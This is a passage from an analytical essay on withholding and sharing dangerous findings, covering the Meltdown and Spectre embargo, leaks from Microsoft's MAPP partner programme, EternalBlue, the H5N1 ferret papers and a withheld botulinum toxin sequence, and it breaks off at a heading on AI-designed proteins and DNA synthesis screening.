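Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August. According to TechTarget, Project Zero granted extra time on 7 August, and the companies eventually planned to publish on 9 January 2018. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that the companies later told Congress that Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting them, and had extended it because the flaws and the fixes were complex. According to AppleInsider, the companies expected to have distributed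 most of their planned software fixes by 9 January.

Intel first told the computer makers that buy its chips about the flaws on 29 November, under a confidentiality agreement. TechTarget could not establish why Intel waited almost six months.

Several other research teams found the flaws independently and joined the embargo, according to Communications of the ACM. The processor features involved had been in use for decades, and Manion notes that researchers had discussed such problems in 1995. Yet several groups developed working attacks within months of each other. Herr and colleagues saw the same clustering in Android flaws, a much less obscure field. The embargo survived these rediscoveries because the finders reported them. A government or criminal group that found the flaws would have had no reason to report them, and nobody inside the embargo could have known of the discovery.

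### How public code gave the secret away

Linux developers write and review their code in public. In late 2017 they were changing the kernel, the core of the operating system, to better hide its memory from other programs. Willison (2018) calls these patches the biggest public clue to the embargoed flaws and quotes an observer who thought the patches looked like a security fix "being readied under pressure from a deadline". Manion dates the first public information about the flaws to November.

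A tweet then drew wider attention to the work, according to CyberScoop, and the technology site The Register published the story on 2 January. The companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days early.

The DNS patch had been small and could have served many purposes. The Linux change was harder to explain except as a response to a serious hardware problem, and its developers could not easily hide it until the agreed disclosure date. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large.

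### Those outside the circle

CERT/CC and US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that warns American organisations about cyber threats, learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December, and that DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, complained about the secrecy. Of the 12 companies that senators questioned, only IBM said it had contacted the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk. Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Intel told some Chinese customers before it told the US government.

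According to MacRumors (2018), Intel's explanation was that it had no indication that anyone was exploiting the flaws. This is a weak reason, since early notice is most useful before attacks begin. Intel also said it had not analysed the effect on critical infrastructure because it did not expect industrial control systems to be at risk.

An Intel spokeswoman told ITPro that the companies had followed disclosure guidelines that US-CERT itself supported (*Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*). Manion, whose team had written a widely used disclosure guide, thought existing guidance already allowed for telling governments sooner and that the companies had given too much priority to preventing a leak.

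Organisations outside the embargo lost the time they needed to understand the problem. A repost at TechYes, *Intel meltdown spectre no us goverment warning*, says that CERT first advised people to replace their processors, then changed the advice to installing patches. The first advice was close to what a full repair required, but it was of little use to anyone running a data centre. Manion also says that surprised organisations diverted staff from security problems that may have been more pressing. The timing was especially bad for small cloud companies, which faced the most serious form of the risk because their customers shared processors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had known for months.

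### The first patches

Seven months of preparation did not produce reliable fixes. Manion's partial list includes these failures:

- Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable.
- Microsoft's first Meltdown updates for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take full control of the machine.
- Windows updates stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting.
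- Some antivirus programs stopped working on updated Windows machines, with serious consequences for later security updates.

Updates crashed some State Department employees' computers, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). Even updates that worked slowed busy servers, so some operators might have had to buy more servers. Manion advised users to weigh these drawbacks. A cloud host had strong reasons to install the updates, but a home user might gain little, and the operator of an industrial plant should not install them without thorough testing.

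The six lost days explain little of this. Manion points to the complex interaction between processors and operating systems and, in some cases, to a lack of lead time. Some companies that could have found the faults by testing were told late or not at all. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), the chairmen of the two congressional committees similarly argued that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk.

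### What set the length

| | DNS | Meltdown and Spectre |
|---|---|---|
| First makers told | March 2008 | 1 June 2017 |
| Planned date for the details | Early August 2008 | 9 January 2018 |
| Details became public | 21 July 2008 | 3 January 2018 |
| Time from patches to planned details | About 30 days | Little or none for many users |

The Redmond group chose its dates at the first meeting, before anyone could know how fast administrators would patch. It allowed them 30 days, which fit between the release of the patches and Kaminsky's conference talk. For Meltdown and Spectre, the deadline moved to fit the engineering work. That plan gave vendors far more time to write patches, but it set aside no similar period for installing them.

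### A small circle or a large one

The main argument for a small circle is that it is less likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation in the circle has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others.

| Organisations told | Secret survives 1 month | 3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 150 | 86% | 64% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5% | 0.1% |

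If the companies accept a 10% risk of a leak, a group of 10 can keep the flaw secret for about 10 months, but a group of 150 can do so for only three weeks. Manion's rule that a larger group needs a shorter embargo is based on this arithmetic. There are also other reasons to leave some parties out. Some makers' own policies require them to publish sooner than the embargo allows. A company that tells one government has to explain why it did not tell the others, and must trust that government to use the flaw only for defence.

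Manion nevertheless favoured telling more organisations than the chip companies did. CERT/CC usually tells more vendors, and in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had notified, and none by US-CERT. Many of those cases must have attracted far less interest than a flaw in nearly every processor, so the record may understate the risk of leaks when many organisations are told. However, the DNS embargo held while CERT/CC was contacting some 150 vendors.

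Published accounts also do not attribute the early end of either embargo to a vendor breaking its promise. Flake worked from public clues, and the company that confirmed his guess knew about the flaw because Kaminsky had wanted to win over a critic. The work of fixing the processor flaws exposed them. Telling fewer people would not have removed those clues, and a longer embargo gives outsiders more time to notice them. On this evidence, the chip companies may have worried too much about how many people knew and too little about how long the embargo lasted.

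Manion's compromise was to tell people in the order they could act. Chip makers would hear first, because they could change the processors, followed by operating system makers. The largest cloud companies and the bodies that protect critical infrastructure would hear later, but still before the public. Makers whose policies allowed only short embargoes could also be told near the end of the embargo.

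Notice planned for shortly before a disclosure works only if the flaw is still secret when the notice is due. Microsoft had a programme that warned qualified governments five days before a disclosure, but Meltdown and Spectre became public six days early, so a warning timed to the planned date would have come a day after the flaws were public.

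## Leaks from the trusted circle: Microsoft's partner programme and EternalBlue

Companies set up the DNS and processor embargoes for single emergencies, but Microsoft runs a similar arrangement every month. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the patches on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of the month. The programme has run since 2008, so it provides a long record of what happens when a company repeatedly shares dangerous details with the same group.

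### What the partners receive

Microsoft started the programme because attackers had become quick at working out flaws from its monthly updates. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed it, describes antivirus companies racing attackers to study the same updates and write signatures, the patterns a security product uses to recognise and block an attack. Signatures used to arrive hours or days after the patch, but with Microsoft's help most were ready when it came out. They give some protection to customers who want to test a patch before installing it.

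Partners get a technical description of each flaw and instructions for recognising a file or network message that would trigger it. Sometimes they also get a proof of concept, which triggers the flaw without doing further harm, so that they can test their detection signatures. They pay nothing, but they sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not release a signature before the patch.

The programme offers no protection against flaws unknown to Microsoft. Van Horenbeeck adds that a product can block only the attacks it is well placed to detect. A network filter may miss a malicious Office document, because an attacker can encode it in many ways.

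Partners' head start has varied. It was 24 hours until 2013, when Microsoft extended it to three business days, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013). An older set of Microsoft rules gives new partners 24 hours and experienced ones five days. Above them is an invitation-only tier whose members test the guidance. Those members sometimes got notice weeks ahead, according to an April 2021 Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral.

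### One proven leak and two suspected ones

| | Remote Desktop, 2012 | Exchange, 2021 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tells partners | Before the patch | About 18 and 23 February | 24 June, 3 and 7 July |
| First known attack or public exploit | 15 March | 5 January | 7 July |
| Microsoft releases the patch | 13 March | 2 March | 8 July |
| Partner that Microsoft has publicly blamed | Hangzhou DPTech | None | None |

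The 2012 flaw was in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Code that could crash unpatched machines became public two days after the patch. Wee (2012) wrote for Microsoft in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code's details appeared to match what partners had received. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, the code also contained markers that Microsoft's response centre used.

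In May, Microsoft announced that it had expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, for breaching its agreement. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) gives no further detail, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* reports that Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or what exactly DPTech had done. The damage was probably modest, since the patch was already out and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a machine.

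The case of Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, is harder to judge. Schneier's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* quotes a chronology in which defenders first detected the attackers on 5 and 6 January 2021. Microsoft told its partners more than six weeks later, so the partners cannot have been the source of the first attacks.

The suspicion concerns a second, much larger wave of attacks that began around 28 February. Microsoft had sent some partners a proof of concept on 23 February. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*, reported that investigators thought some of the attackers' tools resembled it. TechCentral's unnamed sources said Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies and that more than 60,000 email systems had been compromised.

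Similar code is better evidence of a leak than timing alone, but two programs that exploit the same flaw will share some features. The attackers may also have guessed that a patch was coming and hurried to use the flaw before it arrived. Microsoft said at the time that it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked Proof of Concept*.

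The public evidence of a leak involving SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, is mostly timing. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified partners on three dates, the last of them 7 July 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to the same day and attributes them to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. The Chinese government denied involvement.

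Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro suspected a leak. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, he says partners get the first details two weeks before the patch, which matches the 24 June notice. Microsoft would not tell Satter the status of its investigation.

Even if a partner did leak the SharePoint flaws, much of the harm would have happened without the leak. The known attacks began only a day before the patch, and one group began deploying ransomware later, on 18 July. Microsoft also had to issue new updates because attackers could get around the first ones.

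We can also use the programme's record to estimate roughly how often trusted firms leak. If it had about 80 partners throughout, that makes about 16,000 partner-months by July 2025. One leak in that time would be a rate of 0.006% per partner per month, and three leaks would be 0.02%. Both are well below the 0.1% assumed earlier for the industry-wide embargoes.

But the estimate includes only detected leaks. If a partner quietly passed details to an intelligence service that used them sparingly, the leak would be hard to detect. One former member of the programme told Bloomberg that governments may receive Microsoft's information this way with some frequency.

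### Sorting partners by the laws they live under

In July 2025 Microsoft restricted what it sends to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These partners stopped receiving proof-of-concept code. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reported that they would get only a general description of each flaw, at the same time as the patch.

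Microsoft's current rules are slightly more generous and give them general information six hours ahead. Other partners can get 24 hours' or five days' notice. Every applicant must disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy remain on Microsoft's published partner list.

Expelling Chinese companies from the programme would weaken protection for Microsoft's customers in China, who use these companies' security products, and Microsoft would lose the information they send it about attacks. In 2019 Microsoft named the Chinese companies Qihoo 360 and Tencent among its top three contributors. It removed Qihoo 360 a year later, after the US government put export controls on the company. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Bloomberg that Microsoft would handicap its own intelligence work if it dropped members from unfriendly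 countries. Microsoft also has business to protect in China, which accounted for about 2% of its sales in 2020.

Critics answer that some of these firms are too close to China's own hackers. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) gives the example of Qi An Xin, a MAPP partner that held 13% of i-Soon, a contractor whose employees US prosecutors charged in 2025 with hacking for the Chinese state. Mei Danowski, who writes about China's security industry, thought it reasonable for Microsoft to work with older firms such as Venustech and NSFOCUS if they were not under sanctions.

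The six-hour limit gives a partner less time to misuse the details, but it also leaves an honest partner little time to write and test a signature. Its weakness is that it depends on a firm's legal duties and ignores its conduct. DPTech broke its agreement nine years before China's reporting law existed. To address conduct, Microsoft can put a unique mark in the code it sends out, which lets it trace a leak only if the leaked copy turns up. TechCentral reports that Microsoft had used such marks before 2021 and might do so again.

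### Telling the government first

Manion complained that the chip companies told governments too late about Meltdown and Spectre. China and the EU now require early notice by law, but their terms are quite different.

| | China, since 1 September 2021 | EU, since 11 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must report | Flaws it learns of in its products | Flaws in its products that attackers are already using |
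| Deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for more detail |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

China's rules also forbid anyone to publish a flaw before a fix exists, unless officials agree, or to give unpublished details to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The argument for the rules is that the state can warn hospitals and power companies early, and that makers can no longer ignore reports. The 48-hour reporting duty formally applies only to a product's maker, with others encouraged to report, but it seems to reach further in practice. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud. One of the company's engineers had found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software that Alibaba did not make, and had told the software's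 developers without promptly telling the ministry.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, that the industry ministry shares the reports with bodies that include the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage abroad. In its annual security report for 2022, Microsoft noted that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and said the new rules were a likely reason. This evidence shows that Chinese spies have access to the reports and a motive to use them, but not that they have attacked anyone with a flaw that a company reported under the rules.

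The EU's reporting duty comes from its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices. Supporters argue that when attackers are already using a flaw, silence mainly protects the maker, and that national teams can help other organisations defend themselves before a patch exists.

More than 50 security experts objected in an open letter in October 2023, while the law was still being negotiated. They feared that dozens of agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or governments could use for surveillance. They also thought that hurried reports would distract makers from writing the patch. The final law lets a national team cite security grounds to delay passing a report to other countries. The reporting duty is too recent for there to be much evidence on whether the experts were right.

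The size of such a list depends on how many reports arrive and how long each flaw stays open. If makers report 1,000 flaws a year and fix them in an average of 52 days, the figure Schoen found for 2021, a government that receives every report holds about 142 unpatched flaws at any moment. If it receives only the 5 to 6% that attackers exploit, it holds about eight, and at least one attacker already has each of them. The danger from the EU's list is therefore much smaller, although a leak could still spread a flaw from one group to many.

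### EternalBlue

An intelligence agency can also find a flaw itself and tell nobody. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this with a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. The NSA's exploit, EternalBlue, could take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. Former employees told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, that it had yielded an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

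If yearly rediscovery rates stay constant, the chance that someone else finds such a flaw within five years is 25% at RAND's rate and 67% at the top of Herr and colleagues' range. Something close to this happened with the NSA's tools. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of them since March 2016, including an exploit for a related Windows flaw. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after seeing the NSA use them in an attack.

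In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools for sale. Nobody has publicly established who the group were or how they got the tools. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. Defenders had those 31 days to install the patch only because the group waited. If the group had published everything in August, no Windows user would have had a patch.

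On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine, encrypting files and demanding payment. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's 236 hospital and other trusts in England, and staff cancelled thousands of appointments. The health service's IT body had told trusts in March and April to install the patch, but every infected organisation was running Windows machines that lacked it or were too old to receive ordinary updates. The NSA's warning, Microsoft's patch and the month between the patch and the exploit's publication did not protect these organisations.

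Patching most machines on a network was not always enough either. The NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine on 27 June, 105 days after Microsoft released the patch, also used EternalBlue. Once inside a network, it stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to patched ones.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws and wanted them to report flaws to the makers instead. The US government decides case by case whether to disclose a flaw, through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from the intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much intelligence it would yield. Each year it reviews every decision to keep a flaw secret. Critics object that the NSA,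 which has an interest in keeping flaws, runs the board's secretariat, that flaws bought under a confidentiality agreement can escape review, and that a president can change the process without Congress because it rests on policy. Defenders reply that spying on hostile states requires some unpatched flaws. Outsiders have little data to judge by. The first public figures show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had earlier decided to keep, but not how many it still holds.

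## Withheld biological findings: the H5N1 papers and a botulinum toxin sequence

A biologist who learns how a virus might become more dangerous has no manufacturer to warn, as the NSA could warn Microsoft about EternalBlue. The people who could use the details for protection work in laboratories, health ministries and vaccine companies in many countries. Two disputes between 2011 and 2015 tested whether scientists could share the details with only those people. In the dispute over bird flu, the US government proposed to do this and then gave up. In the dispute over a botulinum toxin, a laboratory withheld a gene sequence until an antitoxin existed, and the government turned out to have one in stock already.

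### Two flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites a World Health Organization (WHO) count of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003. The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors are less likely to test mild cases. In 2011, the virus did not spread easily between people, and virologists did not know whether it could evolve to do so.

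Two groups found evidence that H5N1 might become able to spread through the air between people. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011 and, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

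US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to stop or change either paper. Its members voted unanimously against full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

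Fouchier's team received this advice on 1 December and disagreed with it, but sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The government made the advice public on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) said that officials were working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

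Under this plan for staged release, everyone would learn that H5N1 might become able to spread between people, but only approved researchers would learn the two groups' methods. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* dates the planned publication to March 2012, which left about three months to create the system the plan required.

### The pause and the reversal

In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed them, but the pause lasted about a year. It stopped new experiments but did not settle what should happen to the two finished papers.

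Opposition to the board's plan came largely from outside the US. On 30 December the WHO had warned that the research could undermine its new Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, according to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Under the framework, countries share flu samples in return for better access to vaccines and other benefits. Indonesia had already withheld its H5N1 samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. A country with infected poultry might reasonably ask why it should send viruses to American and European laboratories that would not tell it what they had learned.

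At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The US government then asked its board to review the papers again. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised them, and the board also received unpublished data and a classified briefing.

The board met on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The board added that Fouchier's paper should not include anything that would let a reader build a highly dangerous virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

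The majority thought the revised papers described no such virus, and that knowing the mutations might help health officials judge which natural strains were becoming more dangerous and which vaccines to stockpile. The minority thought the altered virus in Fouchier's paper spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the original, so the paper could help someone cause serious harm soon. It also doubted that natural viruses would evolve along the same path as the laboratory ones, and thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a contagious strain before it spread.

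Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter that the meeting's agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration of the manuscripts". He also warned of another standoff with Fouchier before long. David Relman, who had voted with him, called the concerns legitimate, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, five months after the board's first advice reached the authors. *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

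### Why private sharing failed

The board reversed its position only partly because its view of the danger had changed. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that officials "couldn't make redaction work". They had no good international system for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency wanted the job.

Whoever took on the task would have had to choose the recipients. A laboratory in Egypt or Vietnam, where H5N1 was circulating in poultry, had a stronger practical need to know the mutations than most American universities did. An American agency that refused such a laboratory would have confirmed the fears behind the Geneva letter. But if it accepted laboratories from every country with infected birds, it would have had to trust people it could not easily investigate.

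It would also have had to bind them to secrecy for much longer than software companies do. Most of the secrets Microsoft shares with its partners lose much of their value within weeks, but nothing like a patch existed for the flu methods. A virologist who received the methods would have had to keep them from students and colleagues for years, and might have been unable to publish any work that built on them.

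If 150 laboratories had held the methods for five years and leaked at the rates estimated for Microsoft's partners, the methods would have had an 18% to 57% chance of staying secret. Flu laboratories differ from security companies in many ways, so the true odds could be much better or worse.

The law made partial publication even harder. A 1985 directive from President Reagan left American researchers with a choice between open publication and classification, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. Classifying the flu research was impractical because scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories, one of them in the Netherlands.

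Export control was the other difficulty. US rules largely exempt basic research that anyone can read, because they treat open publication differently from a private transfer of technology. That exemption may no longer apply once a journal removes the methods and an agency sends them only to selected foreign laboratories. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013), several of whose authors had served on the board, reports that the board learned several months after its first decision that export rules and other obstacles left only two options, publishing all of the methods and results or publishing none.

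American rules made it hard to share the H5N1 methods with a few people. Dutch officials took a different view of export law and required a licence even to publish an H5N1 paper openly.

Both sides of the 12 to 6 vote agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The board expected more dangerous findings "in the very near future", so it asked the government to set up such a system quickly.

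### Was publication the right choice?

The case for publishing was that a contagious H5N1 might evolve naturally whatever the journals did. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors. Secrecy hinders terrorists, but also the surveillance teams who watch for dangerous strains in birds. This argument depends on whether those teams can use the information in time. I think the minority had the stronger argument on that point in 2012, because a list of mutations does little good where nobody is collecting samples from sick chickens.

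Publication can also warn well-meaning scientists. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse numbers reported making a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government decided that publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise create something similar by accident. Some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

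Opponents of publishing the flu papers worried mainly about how much work the papers would save an attacker. Lewis and colleagues point out that this depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers, such as state laboratories, could probably reproduce the findings themselves, so secrecy hinders defenders more than it hinders those attackers. Secrecy is more effective against a large number of less skilled attackers, because many of them would never work out the withheld step. Secrecy about software flaws is also less effective against attackers who can find the flaws themselves, and far more people can search a browser for flaws than can run a high-security flu laboratory.

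Many opponents also thought that the researchers should never have done the experiments. That objection is stronger than the one against publication, because the public debate had already revealed which line of research experts feared most, and Fouchier had described his result at a conference before the board met in 2011.

### A toxin without a sequence

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, causes paralysis and is the most poisonous substance known. The US government stockpiles antitoxins in case someone uses it as a weapon. In October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new type of the toxin, the first in more than 40 years, in bacteria from a baby with botulism. The team said the available antitoxins did not work against it.

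The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database. It waived the rule so that nobody could use the sequence to make the toxin before there was a treatment, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. Helen Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin.

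The botulinum case is the clearest of the nine examples of a delay that depends on a condition instead of a date. It also looked much easier to manage than the flu dispute, because defenders needed one specific product, only a small number of specialist laboratories could work on it, and everyone could see what would make publication safer. Casadevall and colleagues praised the journal and expected the secrecy to be temporary, but they raised three questions that nobody had settled: who would get the sequence in the meantime, who counted as a responsible scientist, and whether the secrecy would ever expire.

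| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first ask for the bacteria |
| May 2012 | Officials from several agencies meet Arnon and ask again |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receive the bacteria |
| December 2014 | Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publish the sequence |
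| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their antitoxin tests |

The officials wanted the bacteria to test whether the stockpiled antitoxin worked. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) quotes a September 2012 email in which Michael Kurilla, an NIH biodefence official, told Arnon he was close to giving up. Researchers elsewhere were also unsuccessful. Andreas Rummel, a toxin specialist in Hannover, asked for at least part of the sequence because laboratories could not recognise patients poisoned by the new toxin without it. He says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

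In later CDC tests, the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice and nerve cells from the toxin. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) explains that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and that the part the immune system recognises closely resembled one of them. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team got a different result because it used an older and possibly weaker military antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*.

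The published papers already contained a hint of this. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, noted that combinations of existing antitoxins had protected mice in the California team's experiments, which suggested the toxin was a hybrid. But other scientists could not confirm this without the bacteria or the sequence.

The secrecy therefore delayed the test that would have ended it. FDA scientists published the sequence 11 months after the CDC received the bacteria. If Arnon had sent the bacteria when the CDC first asked, work at the same pace would have finished by the end of 2012, about ten months before the papers came out, and the journal might have had no reason to withhold anything.

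### Who decides that the condition is met

The journal's editors wrote in 2013 that a government committee had reviewed and approved the papers. Korch (2014) corrected this on behalf of the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. Officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The laboratory that asked for secrecy also controlled the material others needed to check whether secrecy was still necessary.

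Arnon had reasons for caution. One of the journal's outside reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it, and suggested waiting a year or two to publish everything, once countermeasures existed. Fouchier told Branswell something similar, asking, "Why rush now?" David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, answered that other scientists needed to know about the toxin promptly. That is a fair reason to publish a warning, but a warning is more useful if its readers can act on it.

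Keeping the sequence secret was also difficult. Arnon worried that hackers might steal it and that anyone could request it under California's public records law. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives. NPR used the same law to obtain his correspondence.

The condition for releasing the sequence was also less clear than it looked, because an antitoxin can exist and still be too weak, too scarce or too expensive to protect many people. In *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* (2016), Fan, Barash and colleagues, including Arnon, argued that existing antitoxins worked only in very large amounts relative to the toxin and that better ones were needed. Somebody has to decide how much protection is enough, and in this case federal scientists did so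 by sequencing the gene again themselves and releasing the sequence six months before the CDC's full results appeared in a journal.

Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the biosecurity board, argued that the laboratories that eventually received the bacteria could also have received the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. These laboratories were approved under the Select Agent rules, which control who may hold dangerous germs and toxins in the US. He thought a neutral third party could have held the sequence, to stop a discoverer from using secrecy against competitors, and a sunset clause could have forced its eventual release.

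His proposal suggests that controlled sharing may still be possible in biology despite the failure over H5N1. A few American laboratories that already handle botulinum toxin are much easier to choose, check and hold to an agreement than flu laboratories around the world. The export rules would still have been a problem for Rummel in Hannover.

### Rules for experiments, not for sharing

The US government has rewritten its rules on dangerous biological research several times since then. Its first policy on federally funded dual-use research came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. The policy required agencies to look for risky projects involving certain dangerous germs and toxins. Agencies could ask authors to leave details out of a paper, but the policy set up no system for sharing them with anyone else.

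In October 2014, after accidents at CDC laboratories, the US government suspended funding for some gain-of-function studies, which may make a germ more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in December 2017 and began reviewing such studies before funding them. A 2024 policy combined the rules for dual-use research with those for research on germs that could cause pandemics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy and to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

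The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a ban on federal funding for such research, reviews of borderline projects and tighter limits on work abroad. Agencies have up to 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Other scientists, including some who want stricter rules, fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

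The main duties that Mondaq lists concern review, certification, monitoring and reporting. They do not include the controlled-sharing system the board asked for in 2012, and no earlier policy created one. The board also wanted officials to catch risky projects before experiments began, and the newer rules do more of that. But a funding ban cannot prevent a surprise like the California toxin, which came from a sick baby, not a risky experiment.

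Journal editors have therefore had to make most of these decisions themselves, and *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* notes that they have usually chosen to publish. Tiered access to sensitive biological data eventually came through a nonprofit, after researchers found that AI-designed proteins could get past the screening of DNA orders.

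## AI-designed proteins and the repair of DNA synthesis screening

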